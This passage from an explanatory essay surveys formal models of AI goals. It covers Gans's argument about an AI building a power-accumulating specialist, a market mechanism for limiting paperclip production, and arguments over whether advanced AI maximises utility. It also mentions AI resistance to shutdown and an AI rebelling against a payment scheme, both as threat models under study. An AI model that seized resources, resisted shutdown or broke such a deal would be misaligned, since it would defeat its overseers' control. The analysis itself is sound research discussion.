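
| Utility from n paperclips | Switches the specialist on if the chance of obedience is above |
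|---|---|
| n | 1 in 10 million |
| log(1 + n) | about 22% |
| 1 − e^(−0.01n) | about 63% |

Gans considers whether the AI could design a specialist that hands over its gains and then stops. He argues that the specialist would doubt whether its job was finished and keep accumulating power. That is a reason to expect disobedience, but an AI with linear utility would need to be almost certain of it before deciding not to build the specialist. This restraint is therefore least reliable for the classic paperclip maximiser, whose utility is linear.

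The result also depends on the assumption that the AIs are separate. If an AI can make itself more powerful and keep its original goal, it doesn't have to trust another AI, and the model again predicts that it takes everything. Gans says his paper can't settle whether this is possible, and he presents his result as a set of conditions, not as a reason for complacency.

*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a different way to limit paperclip production, using a market mechanism that accounts for the cost each agent's actions impose on others. As paperclips use up more of the environment, other agents gain more from stopping production. The mechanism stops it once their combined gain exceeds the paperclip maker's gain from continuing. Unlike Gans's argument, this approach works even if the AI can improve itself, but it needs an institution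 that the AI can't overpower, which Gans's economy lacks.

### Is there a utility function at all?

All these models assume that an agent has one stable utility function and maximises it. None of them varies this assumption, so their agreement is not evidence for it.

According to a well-known argument, an advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility, because otherwise it could be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers a proof to a page, a page to a note, and a note to a proof, and will pay one credit each time it swaps for something it prefers. Starting with a proof, it pays for a note, then for a page, then for a proof, and ends where it began with three credits fewer. An advanced AI would presumably avoid such losses.

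In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales concludes that this argument fails, although he thinks the way it fails can teach us about how to model advanced AI. One problem is that an agent can avoid a loss without changing its preferences. The agent in the example could look three trades ahead and refuse the first one, or it might never meet anyone who offers the whole sequence.

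An agent that can't compare some options violates the first von Neumann–Morgenstern condition, but it can also avoid exploitation. Suppose it has no preference between 10 proofs and 10 pages, or between 10 pages and 9 proofs. It might swap 10 proofs for 10 pages and then swap the pages for 9 proofs, which would leave it worse off. If it never accepts something worse than what it has already given up, it will refuse the second swap, even though it still has no preference between the pages and either number of proofs.

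Even where the conclusion holds, it may predict very little. Any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories, such as one that gives 1 to the history the agent brings about and 0 to all others. An AI that always does what it is told maximises a function of this kind, and it can avoid exploitation without wanting paperclips. The models assume more narrowly that the AI's utility depends on goods or resources, which doesn't follow from its avoiding exploitation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a similar question about arguments that AIs will resist being switched off, and suggests that a clearer view of the problem may undermine some traditional arguments for existential risk.

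*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a strict utility maximiser would be bad at its job because it would ignore ideas that don't obviously serve its goal and would have to evaluate an unmanageable number of possible plans. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but brings rust, and replacing metal with concrete brings new problems. According to the paper, it is astronomically unlikely that such an AI could wipe out humanity. This is a fair objection to an agent that calculates every consequence, but an agent can be dangerous without doing that. In the experiment with the simulated cart, a trained agent used rough learned rules and still came within about 4% of the best possible time.

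The case for expecting something like a utility maximiser is stronger when it rests on training and competition. Developers reward systems for high scores, and an agent that works against itself wastes effort and scores lower. A system that runs a business will receive many offers, and if its preferences are circular, somebody will exploit them for profit until its developer fixes them. GPT-3.5 made more consistent budget choices than people did, which is some evidence that training produces consistency.

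The experiments with language models found that choices changed with the wording and that preferences didn't carry over reliably from one task to another. A system can come close to maximising some function in each conversation, but that function can differ between conversations. Even within a single long task, small models drifted from balancing two needs to serving one.

Some conclusions require weaker assumptions about the agent's preferences than others. An agent will run down the goods its objective omits if it keeps accepting changes that raise its score, even if it can't rank most other outcomes. Gans's AI only has to prefer some paperclips to none. The payment scheme requires much more, because the AI must compare gambles by expected utility, and its utility curve must stay the same from when it accepts the deal until it has a chance to rebel. If describing the same offer differently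 can change what a model chooses, the developer can't calculate the necessary payment from a single curve.
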